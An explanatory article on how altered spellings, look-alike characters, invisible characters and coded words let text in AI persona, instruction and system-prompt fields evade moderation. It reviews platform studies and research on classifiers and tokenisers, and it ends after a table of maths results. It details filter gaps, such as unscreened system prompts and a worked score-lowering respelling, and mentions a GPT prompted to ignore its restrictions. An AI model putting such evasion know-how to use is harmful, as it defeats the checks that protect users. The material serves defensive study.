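# How misspellings, look-alike characters and coded words get past safety checks on AI persona and instruction fields

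## What are persona and instruction fields, and who checks what is written in them?

Many AI chat services let users save a text that the language model receives in every later conversation. The saved text box or file is a persistent configuration field. A persona field describes a character, with details such as a name, personality and backstory, while an instruction field tells the model how to behave, for instance to answer briefly or to write code in a particular language. Services forbid some kinds of content in these fields and often enforce the rules with automatic checks, which range from plain word lists to other language models.

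Orthographic evasion means changing how a word is written so that a filter misses it but the intended reader still understands it. Email spammers did this to get past word filters, and social media users do something similar with algospeak, the spellings and coded words they adopt to avoid automated moderation. In a persistent configuration field, the intended reader is a language model, and some users write forbidden text so that the check misses it but the model still follows it. The check's error then lasts for as long as the text stays saved.

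As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot service forbids promoting gambling, and a user wants to create a friendly character who steers every conversation towards an online casino and its offer of free chips.

### Where users save text

Custom instructions are the simplest field. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), the post that launched the feature, gives the example of a teacher who plans third-grade science lessons and can save that fact once instead of repeating it. The instructions now apply to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others.

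Character.AI, a website where users build chatbots for one another, has several persona fields for each chatbot. A user might enter the name "Captain Mara", a greeting in which she welcomes the visitor aboard her ship, and a definition that describes her history and way of speaking. Lee and Joseph (2025) describe these fields in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, for which they collected about three million chatbot pages. The greeting opens the conversation, so it is shown to the visitor and included in the model's input. A long description can run to 500 characters and a definition to 32,000, but only a third of the chatbots had a long description and only 4 per cent had a definition. A check on greetings alone would therefore cover most of what people write on the site but miss the definition, which has by far the most room for instructions.

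A custom chatbot published for others usually relies on a system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. A recipe helper's system prompt might tell the model to suggest vegetarian dishes and give amounts for four people. OpenAI's version, the custom GPT, combines instructions with sample questions, reference files and tools, according to the company's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and move their authors to plugins, packages that can hold the same kind of instructions. Some workspaces have until 28 February 2027, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*.

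Saved memory is different because the user may never have typed the text into a field. If someone tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian, it can use that fact in later chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, so another person's email can also affect a later reply.

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code, read instruction files. Such a file might contain an instruction to run all tests before reporting a task as finished. OpenAI's products use skills, which are sets of reusable instructions that can include examples and code. Memory and skills fit the definition of a persistent configuration field a little loosely, because ChatGPT uses them when they seem relevant, whereas custom instructions apply to every chat.

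### How saved text reaches the model

A language model keeps no record of its own from one request to the next. The service has to send everything the model needs each time, and it does so roughly as follows:

1. The user saves the text, and the service stores it with the account or the character.
2. Someone opens a conversation and sends a message.
3. The service assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read for this reply: the company's own instructions, the saved text, the conversation so far and the new message.
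4. The model generates a reply from the whole context.
5. At the next message the service assembles the context again, with the saved text in it.

On the day custom instructions appeared, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal part of how they are added to its prompt. *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the wording, in which the system prompt introduced the saved text as a user profile "shown to you in all conversations they have". OpenAI may well have changed the wording since.

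Steps 3 and 5 determine how much harm one mistaken approval can do. If a filter misses a single chat message about free chips, the damage is mostly confined to that conversation. If it misses the same words in a persona field, the model receives them at every turn, for every visitor. The median character in Lee and Joseph's data had 373 interactions, which is probably higher than the median for the whole site, because they began with creators featured on the homepage and worked outwards through the accounts those creators followed. Custom instructions normally affect only the person who saved them. Custom GPTs ignore a user's saved memory and custom instructions, so bad text there does not automatically spread to the GPT.

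### Misspellings, substituted characters and coded words

Computers store each character as a number, called its code point. The Latin letter a has the code point 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same has 1072. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. If someone spells "casino" with the Cyrillic letter, people can still read it, but a program that compares the word with a stored list finds no match. Some characters, such as the zero-width space, are invisible. Putting one in the middle of "casino" splits the word in two for a simple matching program, though a reader sees no change.

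Language models and many classifiers read text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a token as about four characters. A familiar word may be a single token, while an unusual spelling of it usually becomes several.

Misspellings, character substitutions and coded words need different remedies. A spelling corrector has a fair chance of fixing a misspelling such as "cassino", because most of the letters are unchanged. Character substitution replaces a letter with a digit, a symbol or a homoglyph (a look-alike character), or inserts an invisible character. Normalisation, which rewrites text into a standard form before it is checked, can undo much of this. A coded word is an ordinary or invented word that a group uses in place of one that a filter would flag. If the group calls the casino "the bakery" and the free chips "warm rolls",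 every letter is correct and there is nothing to normalise, so a checker has to know the usage or infer it from context. Good results on a test of scrambled spelling are therefore very little evidence of how well a filter handles coded words.

### Where a check can sit

A service can check a field at four points, and it can use more than one.

| Point | Text the check covers | How often it runs | Main gap |
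|---|---|---|---|
| On saving | The whole field | Once per edit | What the model later does with the text |
| On publishing | The whole character or chatbot | Once per published version | Anything that stays private |
| On each message | The newest message, plus the saved text if the service includes it | Every turn | The saved text, if the service leaves it out |
| On each reply | The model's output | Every turn | Replies that themselves use coded words |

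Checking a text when it is saved takes little computing, because the service reads it once however many conversations follow. A full Character.AI definition of 32,000 characters is about 8,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, so reading it again at each of 373 interactions would take nearly three million tokens. Repeating the check would also add little, since the same checker will mostly return the same verdict on the same text. It makes sense to check a saved text again when the author edits it, or when the service updates its word list or classifier and can catch a spelling it missed before.

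Altered spelling is less likely to get past a check on the model's replies than a check on the persona field. The field may contain "cassino" while the model writes "casino" to the visitor, which gives the filter a normal word to check. Services usually stream a reply, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it. However, OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only once the reply is complete, so the service must either hold the text back until then or show it before the scores arrive.

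### What does the checking

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or patterns. A program can compare a text with thousands of entries using very little computing power, and anyone can see afterwards which entry matched. A blocklist matches text without regard to meaning, so an entry for "free chips" will also catch a persona who offers free chips at a fish-and-chip shop.

A shallow classifier is a small model that scores text mainly from the words or word pieces in it. Developers train it on examples people have labelled as acceptable or violating. It takes little computing power to run and can weigh several words together, so that "chips" beside "vinegar" scores lower than "chips" beside "roulette". Its ability to detect a word depends heavily on the spellings in its training examples.

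A language-model judge is a large language model that checks text against a written policy. It can consider the whole character description at once, connect a hint in one sentence to what it refers to in another, and apply a new rule without new training examples. It is also the slowest and most expensive of these checkers, and its cost rises with the length of the field.

Some commercial products do not fit under just one of these headings, and customers cannot always tell what runs inside them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is free for developers, looks like a classifier from the outside because it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Gambling is not one of the categories, so the service in the example would need a separate check for it even if every word were spelled correctly.

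Two numbers describe how well any checker works. The catch rate is the share of violating texts it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts it flags. Both matter because violations are usually rare. Suppose users save 100,000 new characters in a week and 1,000 of them promote gambling. A check with a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent flags 900 of the gambling characters and 1,980 acceptable ones. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, and 100 gambling characters still go live.

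A service can change the score at which it acts on text, either to miss fewer violations and flag more harmless text, or the reverse. Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening product, offers three such settings. The most sensitive flags text on even a slight indication of a violation, and Google advises against using it for general content categories because it blocks too much harmless material. A service can therefore do only so much about odd spellings by raising the sensitivity.

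### What the companies say they check

When OpenAI launched custom instructions in July 2023, it said its Moderation API "is designed to help ensure instructions won't be saved" if they violate its usage policies. It added that the model can also refuse or ignore instructions that lead to replies violating those policies. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what share of violating instructions the check catches. Its current help page for the feature covers limits and settings but does not mention the check.

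The documented check on custom GPTs happens mainly at publication. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company uses automated tools such as its moderation API to flag potentially problematic GPTs, and may then prevent their distribution. The author can edit the GPT or appeal. Users can also report a GPT, and automated systems and trained staff review the reports. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that an author whose GPT fails the check can still keep it private and use it. The publication check therefore protects other users from the text, while the author's own conversations depend on the checks OpenAI runs on messages and replies in ChatGPT.

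The newer formats get more scrutiny before use. OpenAI scans every uploaded skill and then makes it available, requires the user to review it or keeps it blocked, according to *Skills in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* says that plugins must pass automated skill scans and then a review to enter the public directory. Any later change to a skill requires a new upload with its own checks, so an author can't get a clean text approved and then rewrite it unchecked. OpenAI's account of saved memory explains how users can review and delete entries but doesn't mention a comparable scan.

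Developers who build their own chatbots often buy a guardrail, a product that screens the text going into and out of a model. Several guardrails screen only part of the text the model receives, at least by default.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* that a guardrail assesses a system prompt only if the developer wraps the text in a special marker. Without the marker, it examines the user's messages but not the system prompt. Lakera, a security company, lists system and developer messages as "not screened" in *Screening Agent Conversations* and offers no detector for them because it considers them trusted context. Microsoft's documentation for the older version of its Foundry platform says the default filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the latest user message. OpenAI's moderation endpoint can score "the model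 input", but the company does not specify whether that includes system instructions.

A developer that wrote its own system prompt, such as a bank setting up an assistant, can reasonably trust it and has little need to screen it at every turn. That trust isn't justified on a persona platform, where a stranger writes the character and the service pastes the stranger's words into the system prompt. Lakera recognizes the general danger in the case of tool definitions, which are descriptions of the outside functions a model can call. It warns that a poisoned definition can become a persistent attack, and where a customer enables this screening, its product examines every definition on every call. A persona field written by an untrusted user poses much the same problem.

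Whether the system prompt is checked can also depend on the software between the application and the guardrail. agentgateway, a program that routes requests to language models, includes the system prompt in its request check by default. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes a similar connection that checks user text but, for requests in Anthropic's format, does not check the separate system field. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a setup in which requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.

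A service can get around the default fairly easily by marking the saved text for inspection, where the product allows this, or by submitting the text separately when the user saves it. AWS's *Concepts* describes a suitable Amazon interface, a set of checks that accept text with a system label and return scores. The application then decides whether to block the text. None of this documentation gives a catch rate for saved fields, whether the spelling is normal or altered.

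## What has been found in these fields on real platforms?

Outsiders cannot easily measure how well a platform checks its saved fields, because they can see only the text that users managed to save and publish, not the text that was rejected. Three research groups have studied such published text on a large scale, two on character chatbot websites and one on the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for custom GPTs. They found some respelled names and coded words, but also many violations in plain, correctly spelled language.

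### Character.AI's keyword filter

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) came across Character.AI's moderation while studying what people want from character chatbots. They started with the site map, which listed 840,161 chatbots in April 2025, and found more on creators' pages. By August they had collected the descriptions of 5,761,412 chatbots from 337,863 creators. They analysed 2,468 of these closely: 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 picked at random from those in English.

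The researchers confirmed that Character.AI uses a basic keyword filter to stop people entering slurs, profanity and similar words when they create a chatbot. But they found a chatbot whose text described the character as a paedophile. They reported it to the company, and it was still on the site several months later.

A single chatbot is little evidence of how much the filter catches overall. But nobody had disguised the word, so better handling of odd spellings would not have helped. The word may not have been on the blocklist, since a crime story or a character who supports survivors of abuse could use it legitimately. The filter may have covered only some of the fields, or the creator may have saved the text before the company added the word to its list. None of these possibilities explains why the chatbot stayed up after the report, when the company could have judged it without a filter.

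Existing text can stay in use after a platform restricts the words in it. In late 2024 reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, noticed that Character.AI appeared to have restricted the word "suicide" in character profiles. They could still reach some suicide-themed characters they had talked to before and start new chats with them. This would happen if the company checked text only when someone saved it, but the reporters could not see how the filter worked.

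Character.AI said in 2024 that it checks user-created characters with "industry-standard and custom blocklists that are regularly updated", according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The statement came around the time that the family of a 14-year-old user who had taken his own life sued the company. Character.AI had recently removed a group of characters and planned to add them to its custom blocklists. It repeated the statement to Futurism when the site asked about missing Harry Potter characters.

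Regular updates to the word list help against a new respelling only after somebody notices it, and they don't help against a plain word that the company leaves off the list. A newer company document, updated in May 2026, mentions proprietary tools that try to block some violating content before users can post it. That sentence appears in *Character.ai Privacy Policy* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, and it doesn't specify whether the tools go beyond word lists.

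### Which fields affect the chatbot

A filter can also miss text because it doesn't check the field containing it. To test which fields reach the model, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, stated its age, 21, in only the tagline, description, greeting or definition of each copy, and asked each one how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so the model evidently receives all four fields. Even the tagline, which holds only 50 characters and exists mainly to help visitors find the chatbot, can change the model's replies.

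Another 50 copies had conflicting ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. No field consistently overrode the others. The more the fields disagreed, the more often the chatbot gave an age that appeared in none of them.

In the casino example, a creator could therefore write an innocent greeting and put the instruction to recommend the casino in the tagline. A harmless description elsewhere would not reliably cancel that instruction. Platforms also add fields, as Character.AI did in July 2025 when it began letting creators add more than one greeting, and the company has to extend the check to each new one.

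### Fiction and typing mistakes

Many acceptable persona fields contain alarming words. Kieserman and colleagues found explicit links to violence in 22 per cent of the popular chatbots and 12 per cent of the random sample, usually without very graphic language. Eight per cent of the popular chatbots featured the mafia or another organised crime group. A blocklist entry for "murder" would therefore wrongly flag many acceptable personas.

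Ordinary typing mistakes are also common. One character with more than 23 million interactions has a typo in the word "violent" in its text. When the researchers searched Reddit for posts about addiction to the site, they included "adict" as well as "addict" to catch misspelled posts. A misspelled word in a persona field is therefore weak evidence that its author was trying to evade a filter.

Platforms can direct their effort better by using popularity. The median chatbot in the full collection had 733 interactions, while the median among the popular ones was nearly 29 million. Human reviewers could read the full text of the few thousand most popular characters, however it is spelled, and so cover a large share of what visitors encounter.

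The study also drew on 2,078 Reddit posts, some of them about the separate filter on the chatbots' replies. Some users complained that the filter blocked mild scenes of kissing or cuddling but let through remarks that degraded people for their gender or ability. Others swapped advice on getting around it, including changing the wording of their messages. These are users' own accounts of conversations, so they are not evidence of what people write in saved fields.

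### Character.AI's sale

Most of these observations date from 2024 and 2025, and Character.AI may soon have a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the consumer platform, at over $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bidder. The attorneys general of 42 states had moved to block the sale over concerns about children's private data.

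The sale still needs court approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. According to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the site will keep running and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The buyer would therefore take over millions of persona fields that earlier versions of the filter let through. The buyer has committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement does not mention the blocklists or any plan to recheck old characters.

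### Respelled names and indirect terms

The clearest evidence of altered spelling in persona fields comes from *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by Graphika, a company that analyses online communities. Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for harmful characters active at the end of January 2025. To learn how creators work, it also gathered the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums and read public discussions on 4chan and Discord.

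Graphika found creators using alternative spellings in their characters' names. For example, they often changed the spelling of the name of the man accused of shooting the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, and relied on the character's picture to show who he was. Similarly, if a platform banned the name "Captain Mara", a creator could save "Captian Marra" with her usual portrait, and visitors would recognise her.

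According to Graphika, creators "almost certainly" did this to avoid filters for specific words. Graphika uses that phrase when its analysts put the likelihood at 95 to 99 per cent. The analysts do not describe asking any creators about their reasons or trying to save the same character under the normal spelling. A creator might instead have mistyped an unfamiliar surname or wanted to mark the character as fictional. The picture supports Graphika's interpretation, since someone who displays the man's face is unlikely to be trying to hide his identity from visitors.

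Other creators used indirect terms for forbidden topics. Graphika considers it "likely", meaning a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, that they did so to get around moderation. In eating-disorder communities, for instance, a famous singer's name on a chatbot signals that the chatbot is about eating disorders. Members of such communities once altered their hashtags on social media in a similar way. Blocking the singer's name would also block every ordinary fan character of the singer.

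Some coded language is meant to warn people about content rather than hide it. Creators have borrowed a fan fiction tag for disturbing content, and Graphika thinks they probably use it to protect visitors who would rather avoid such characters. A platform could use the same tag to choose which characters to review more closely.

Graphika also found people using outside catalogues to search a platform's characters. This lets them use terms such as "eating disorder" that the platform's own search may block. Blocking a search term makes the characters harder to find, but anyone with a link can still reach them.

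Spelling is only a small part of Graphika's account, which describes thirteen tactics and habits, including reselling access to AI models, sharing prewritten instructions that weaken a model's safeguards, and giving a character a false age. Even its discussion of indirect terms mentions characters whose descriptions left out an age but named the abuse plainly. The account gives no count of respelled names on any of the five platforms.

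### Custom GPTs that advertise their purpose

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues counted policy violations in the GPT Store from March to October 2024. Every two weeks they entered 10,000 common English words into the store's search box and saved the public details of the GPTs that came up, 755,297 in total. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, scored each GPT's name, description and conversation starters (sample questions for visitors) for violations of OpenAI's policies. Two of the researchers then read the 3,166 GPTs that scored above the cut-off and counted only those that both considered misused, which left 2,051, or about one in 370 of all those collected.

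Many of these GPTs stated their purpose openly. The researchers placed 338 of them under economic harm, which includes gambling, and the most distinctive words in that group included "betting", "odds" and "gambling". A short blocklist could have flagged many of them. Spotting others took some outside knowledge, such as the name of an Indonesian gambling site. The researchers could count a GPT only if its three public fields revealed its purpose, so their method favoured open descriptions.

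The researchers also examined 120 GPTs that the language model had flagged but the human reviewers had not confirmed. Twenty-six were designed to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams, and 22 were games, fiction or role-play. The two reviewers often disagreed over names. In another sample of 120 GPTs, all ones on which they had disagreed, 38 had an alarming name but harmless sample questions, and 37 had the name of a real or fictional criminal. A GPT's name is therefore a poor basis for judging it, even when a filter reads the name correctly.

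OpenAI's own review had left the GPTs available, many of them for months. The researchers reported 1,804 to the company on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later 1,316 (73 per cent) were gone, and more disappeared in the following weeks. OpenAI evidently agreed with most of the researchers' judgements once it had a list.

Five builders created a similar GPT after OpenAI removed the first. One of them did so within days, keeping the same name but dropping the one word that had advertised the GPT's lack of safeguards. Deleting a telltale word is even easier than respelling it, and it leaves no altered spelling for normalisation to correct. The researchers still recognised the new version as misused.

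### GPTs with harmless descriptions

Shen and colleagues have very little direct evidence about the instruction field, because OpenAI shows a GPT's system prompt only to its builder. In one case they got a GPT to reveal its system prompt, which contained instructions for the model to ignore its usual restrictions.

The researchers tested the hidden text indirectly by sending 1,314 of the misused GPTs their own sample questions. About 80 per cent of these GPTs replied without using any tools, so whatever the builder had changed was in the text. In the economic harm category, GPTs without tools answered 77 per cent of the questions. But the researchers report a comparison with ordinary GPT-4o for only one question, and it might have answered many of the others too.

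A builder can also connect a GPT to an outside service, which supplies content that appears in none of the saved fields. One GPT fetched adult material from a Japanese website in this way. GPTs that called outside services answered every sample question about illegal activity, compared with 77 per cent for those without tools. That gap is based on very few cases, because only 49 of the 4,579 conversations involved calls to outside services. GPTs that made these calls answered a smaller share of the economic harm questions than those without tools, mainly because the connections failed.

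Builders can also keep the harmful part out of the description by linking to it. The researchers used VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 90 security companies, to check 26,275 web domains that builders had attached to their GPTs. They identified 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. One builder had attached a suspected malware site to 80 GPTs with titles such as "Logo Creator", and visitors had interacted with those GPTs 139,435 times. Three builders linked to a domain that looked safe but redirected visitors to a malicious one.

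The descriptions of such GPTs can consist entirely of ordinary, correctly spelled words. Even a perfect text filter would not flag them, so the service has to check where the links lead.

### What the count could have missed

The researchers also tried a cheaper method than asking a language model. It measured how close each GPT's text was in meaning to a description of each forbidden use. On the test set, it did no better than flagging everything. Closeness in meaning is a poor guide because "detect AI-generated fake news" is very similar to "generate fake news", but only the second breaks the rules.

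The language-model scoring caught 83 per cent of the violating GPTs in the same test and, judging by the reported figures, wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the acceptable ones. The test was unusually hard because every GPT in it had already received a fairly high score. Across the whole store, the reviewers did not confirm 1,115 of the model's flags. These were more than a third of all the flags, but only about 0.15 per cent of the GPTs the reviewers did not count as misused.

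To see what the scoring had missed, the researchers read a random sample of 120 of the GPTs it had cleared and found no violations. Given the sample size, the true share could still be as high as 2.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or nearly 19,000 GPTs. They then searched the cleared GPTs for the word "jailbreak", a common term for getting a model to drop its safeguards, and found four more that were being misused. A search for the normal spelling would have missed any GPT whose builder had respelled the word.

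### How much misuse depends on spelling

None of the three studies measures what share of violations relied on altered spelling, and their methods make that share difficult to estimate. Graphika looked for characters by entering relevant search terms, so it would find a character with a respelled name only if something else about the character matched them.

Altered spelling may also be more common in the fields that outsiders can't read than in the public ones, but no outside study has been able to check. A creator who wants visitors has a reason to spell a public name normally, since people who search for it may otherwise not find the character. That reason doesn't apply to a system prompt, or to a definition that the creator has kept private on Character.AI, because nobody searches for that text. Misspelling a word there has no drawback for the creator as long as the model still interprets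 it correctly.

A platform's own records would provide much better evidence. If the filter rejects a text and the same user saves it two minutes later with one word respelled, it is fairly clear that the user meant to get around the filter. Staff could also have reviewers check a random sample of saved fields for violations, however they are spelled, and record how each one got through.

Suppose they did this for 100 gambling characters that had passed the check, and found "casino" spelled normally in 60, altered spelling in 15, and coded words or hints in the other 25. Correcting every altered spelling would then catch at most 15 more characters. Finding out why the filter had accepted the normal spelling would help the company far more.

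## Why can a misspelled instruction pass the check and still be obeyed?

A misspelled instruction works only if the check misses a word that the language model recognises. Both receive the same characters, but a blocklist or a shallow classifier identifies a word mainly by its usual spelling, while a large language model can often infer it from the unchanged letters and the surrounding sentences.

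### One changed letter

A simple blocklist program detects only exact matches. "cas1no" differs from "casino" only in its fourth character, but the program reports no match, just as it would for "garden".

The company can add "cas1no" to its list, but the user can then change a different letter. If the letter in position i has kᵢ substitutes, a writer can keep the letter or use any of the substitutes, which gives 1 + kᵢ choices. The number of spellings of a word with n letters, including the normal one, is therefore

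(1 + k₁) × (1 + k₂) × … × (1 + kₙ).

Suppose the letters of "casino" have 1, 3, 2, 3, 1 and 3 substitutes. The word then has 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 768 spellings. Thirteen of them change one letter, 68 change two, and 686 change at least half the letters. If a writer can also choose whether to put a particular invisible character in each of the five gaps between the letters, each spelling has 2⁵ = 32 versions, and the total is 24,576.

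Not all of these spellings are useful. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes discusses a similar count for a six-letter drug name that was common in junk email. Substitutions alone gave 62,424 spellings. Allowing any printable character between the letters gave about 6 × 10²⁰, but Hayes notes that most of those strings would be unreadable to both people and programs. He found only 113 spellings in about 10,000 junk emails. A company that keeps adding the spellings its users try can therefore catch more attempts than these totals suggest, although a user needs only one spelling that is missing from the list.

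A blocklist can also use patterns, which specify the characters allowed in each position. One pattern with the 13 substitutes would cover all 768 spellings of "casino", and converting substitutes back to ordinary letters before matching has much the same effect. Somebody still has to list the substitutes, and a looser pattern flags more harmless text. For example, a pattern that allows a doubled letter would flag a persona who lives in the Italian town of Cassino.

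### How a tokeniser breaks up the word

A shallow classifier doesn't need an exact match, but many classifiers depend on a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, which developers derive from a large collection of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Familiar words are therefore usually single tokens, while unusual spellings are usually split into several.

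A misspelling can become a single token if it is common enough. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which is more likely to be in the vocabulary if the developers built it from web pages than from carefully edited text.

For each token, the classifier looks up a list of numbers that represents what it learned about that token in training. This works well if the tokens keep the meaning of the word. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows how misspellings can cause problems in BERT, a small language model from Google that many developers have adapted into classifiers. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest token in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. It splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which keeps the meaning. But it splits "natuee", a mistyped "nature", into "nat", "ue"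 and "e". It splits "rathee", a mistyped "rather", into "rat" and "hee", so BERT looks up what it learned about "rat", which doesn't help it recognise "rather".

Kumar and colleagues then trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones after replacing random characters with ones from neighbouring keys. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of reviews of a given type that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that type. On one set of reviews, the score was 0.93 for clean text, 0.79 with 5 per cent of characters changed and 0.62 with 10 per cent. The training and test reviews had the same error rate, so training on misspelled text did not prevent the drop.

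Suppose a service checks persona fields with a very simple classifier that adds up one weight per token, and rejects any text that scores above 2. Training has given "casino" a weight of 2.5, "chips" 0.6 and "friendly" −0.3, so "friendly casino chips" scores 2.8 and the service rejects it. If someone writes "cas1no" instead, the tokeniser might split it into "cas", "1" and "no". These pieces occur in many harmless texts and have weights close to zero, so the total falls to about 0.3 and the service accepts the text.

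### Look-alike letters in a trained classifier

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how homoglyphs, such as Cyrillic letters that look Latin, affect a classifier based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The classifier was designed to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, not to filter unsafe content. It caught every AI-written sample in the unaltered test text. The researchers then replaced some of the characters with homoglyphs.

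| Characters replaced | Average replacements per text | AI-written samples missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

Replacing more than 20 per cent had no further effect. Creanga and Dinu think the detector missed these texts because homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Converting the homoglyphs back to Latin letters cut the misses from 41 per cent to 2 per cent, which supports this explanation.

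The percentages probably don't carry over to a safety filter. At its normal setting, the detector also labelled 76 per cent of formal human texts as AI-written, so it flagged text very readily. It seems to have relied on patterns across the whole text. When the researchers tried to lower its score by swapping individual words, they found no worthwhile change in 49 of 50 texts. A gambling filter may depend on just a few words, in which case a user could get past it by changing little more than "casino".

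There is some evidence that it matters which words are altered. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 large language models moderated Chinese text in which some characters were replaced by visually similar forms. When only the words that decided the verdict were altered, such as an insult, the models kept 77.3 per cent of the correct verdicts they had given on the original text. They kept 81.6 per cent when only the surrounding words were altered, and 68.3 per cent when both were.

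Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, found the same general weakness in commercial and open guardrail classifiers.

### How a language model recovers the word

The model behind a chatbot usually has a similar tokeniser, so it too starts with "cas", "1" and "no". It then processes the tokens in a series of steps called layers, each of which updates the model's internal representation of every token using the tokens before it.

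Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, followed this process in Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They split words that are normally single tokens into pieces. At each layer, they checked which word in the vocabulary was closest to the model's representation of the last piece. Around the middle layers, the closest word was the original in more than 80 per cent of cases.

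They then repeated the test with typing errors, made by swapping two letters, deleting one or adding one. At the best layer, the model's representation matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 per cent of cases, and 66 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer. The model may still have understood some of the others, because the test checked for one exact word at one position and did not measure what the model could infer from the rest of the sentence.

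*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines how twelve models assemble a word from its pieces. The model first passes information from the earlier pieces to the last piece, then combines that information with the last piece to represent the whole word. Most of this happens in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers.

A model can fail to recover a word from its pieces even if every letter is correct. Llama2-7B recovers "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced". But given "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. Whether a model understands a respelled word therefore depends partly on where the tokeniser splits it.

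Models also use the wider context. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They chose questions that each model could answer, then inserted a character into an important word. For example, "young" became "youneg", which split into "you" and "neg". The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86 per cent correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter one answered 95 per cent.

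The researchers then switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons (the model's small processing units) that responded most strongly to typing errors. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 86 to 73 per cent on misspelled questions and from 100 to 84 per cent on correctly spelled ones. These neurons evidently also help with ordinary language, so a developer probably couldn't stop a model from understanding misspellings without making it worse at understanding correctly spelled text.

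Models also seem to understand familiar kinds of misspelling better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared random errors with realistic ones, such as pressing a neighbouring key. With about seven errors for every ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8 per cent of school maths problems containing realistic errors, but 12 per cent of those containing random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's training text contained similar realistic errors. The same may apply to substitutions that are common online, such as 1 for i.

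### Maths problems full of invisible characters

Large models can also handle text with much heavier damage than a few typing errors. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, found this while looking for a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. The question looks normal on the screen, but anyone who copies it copies those characters too. With one insertion each time, the word "the" becomes six tokens, one for each letter and one for each invisible character.

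The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. One problem asks how many bolts of cloth a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white. The researchers inserted one, two or three invisible characters after each ordinary character, picking them at random from a set of 256. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

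| Model | Normal text | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
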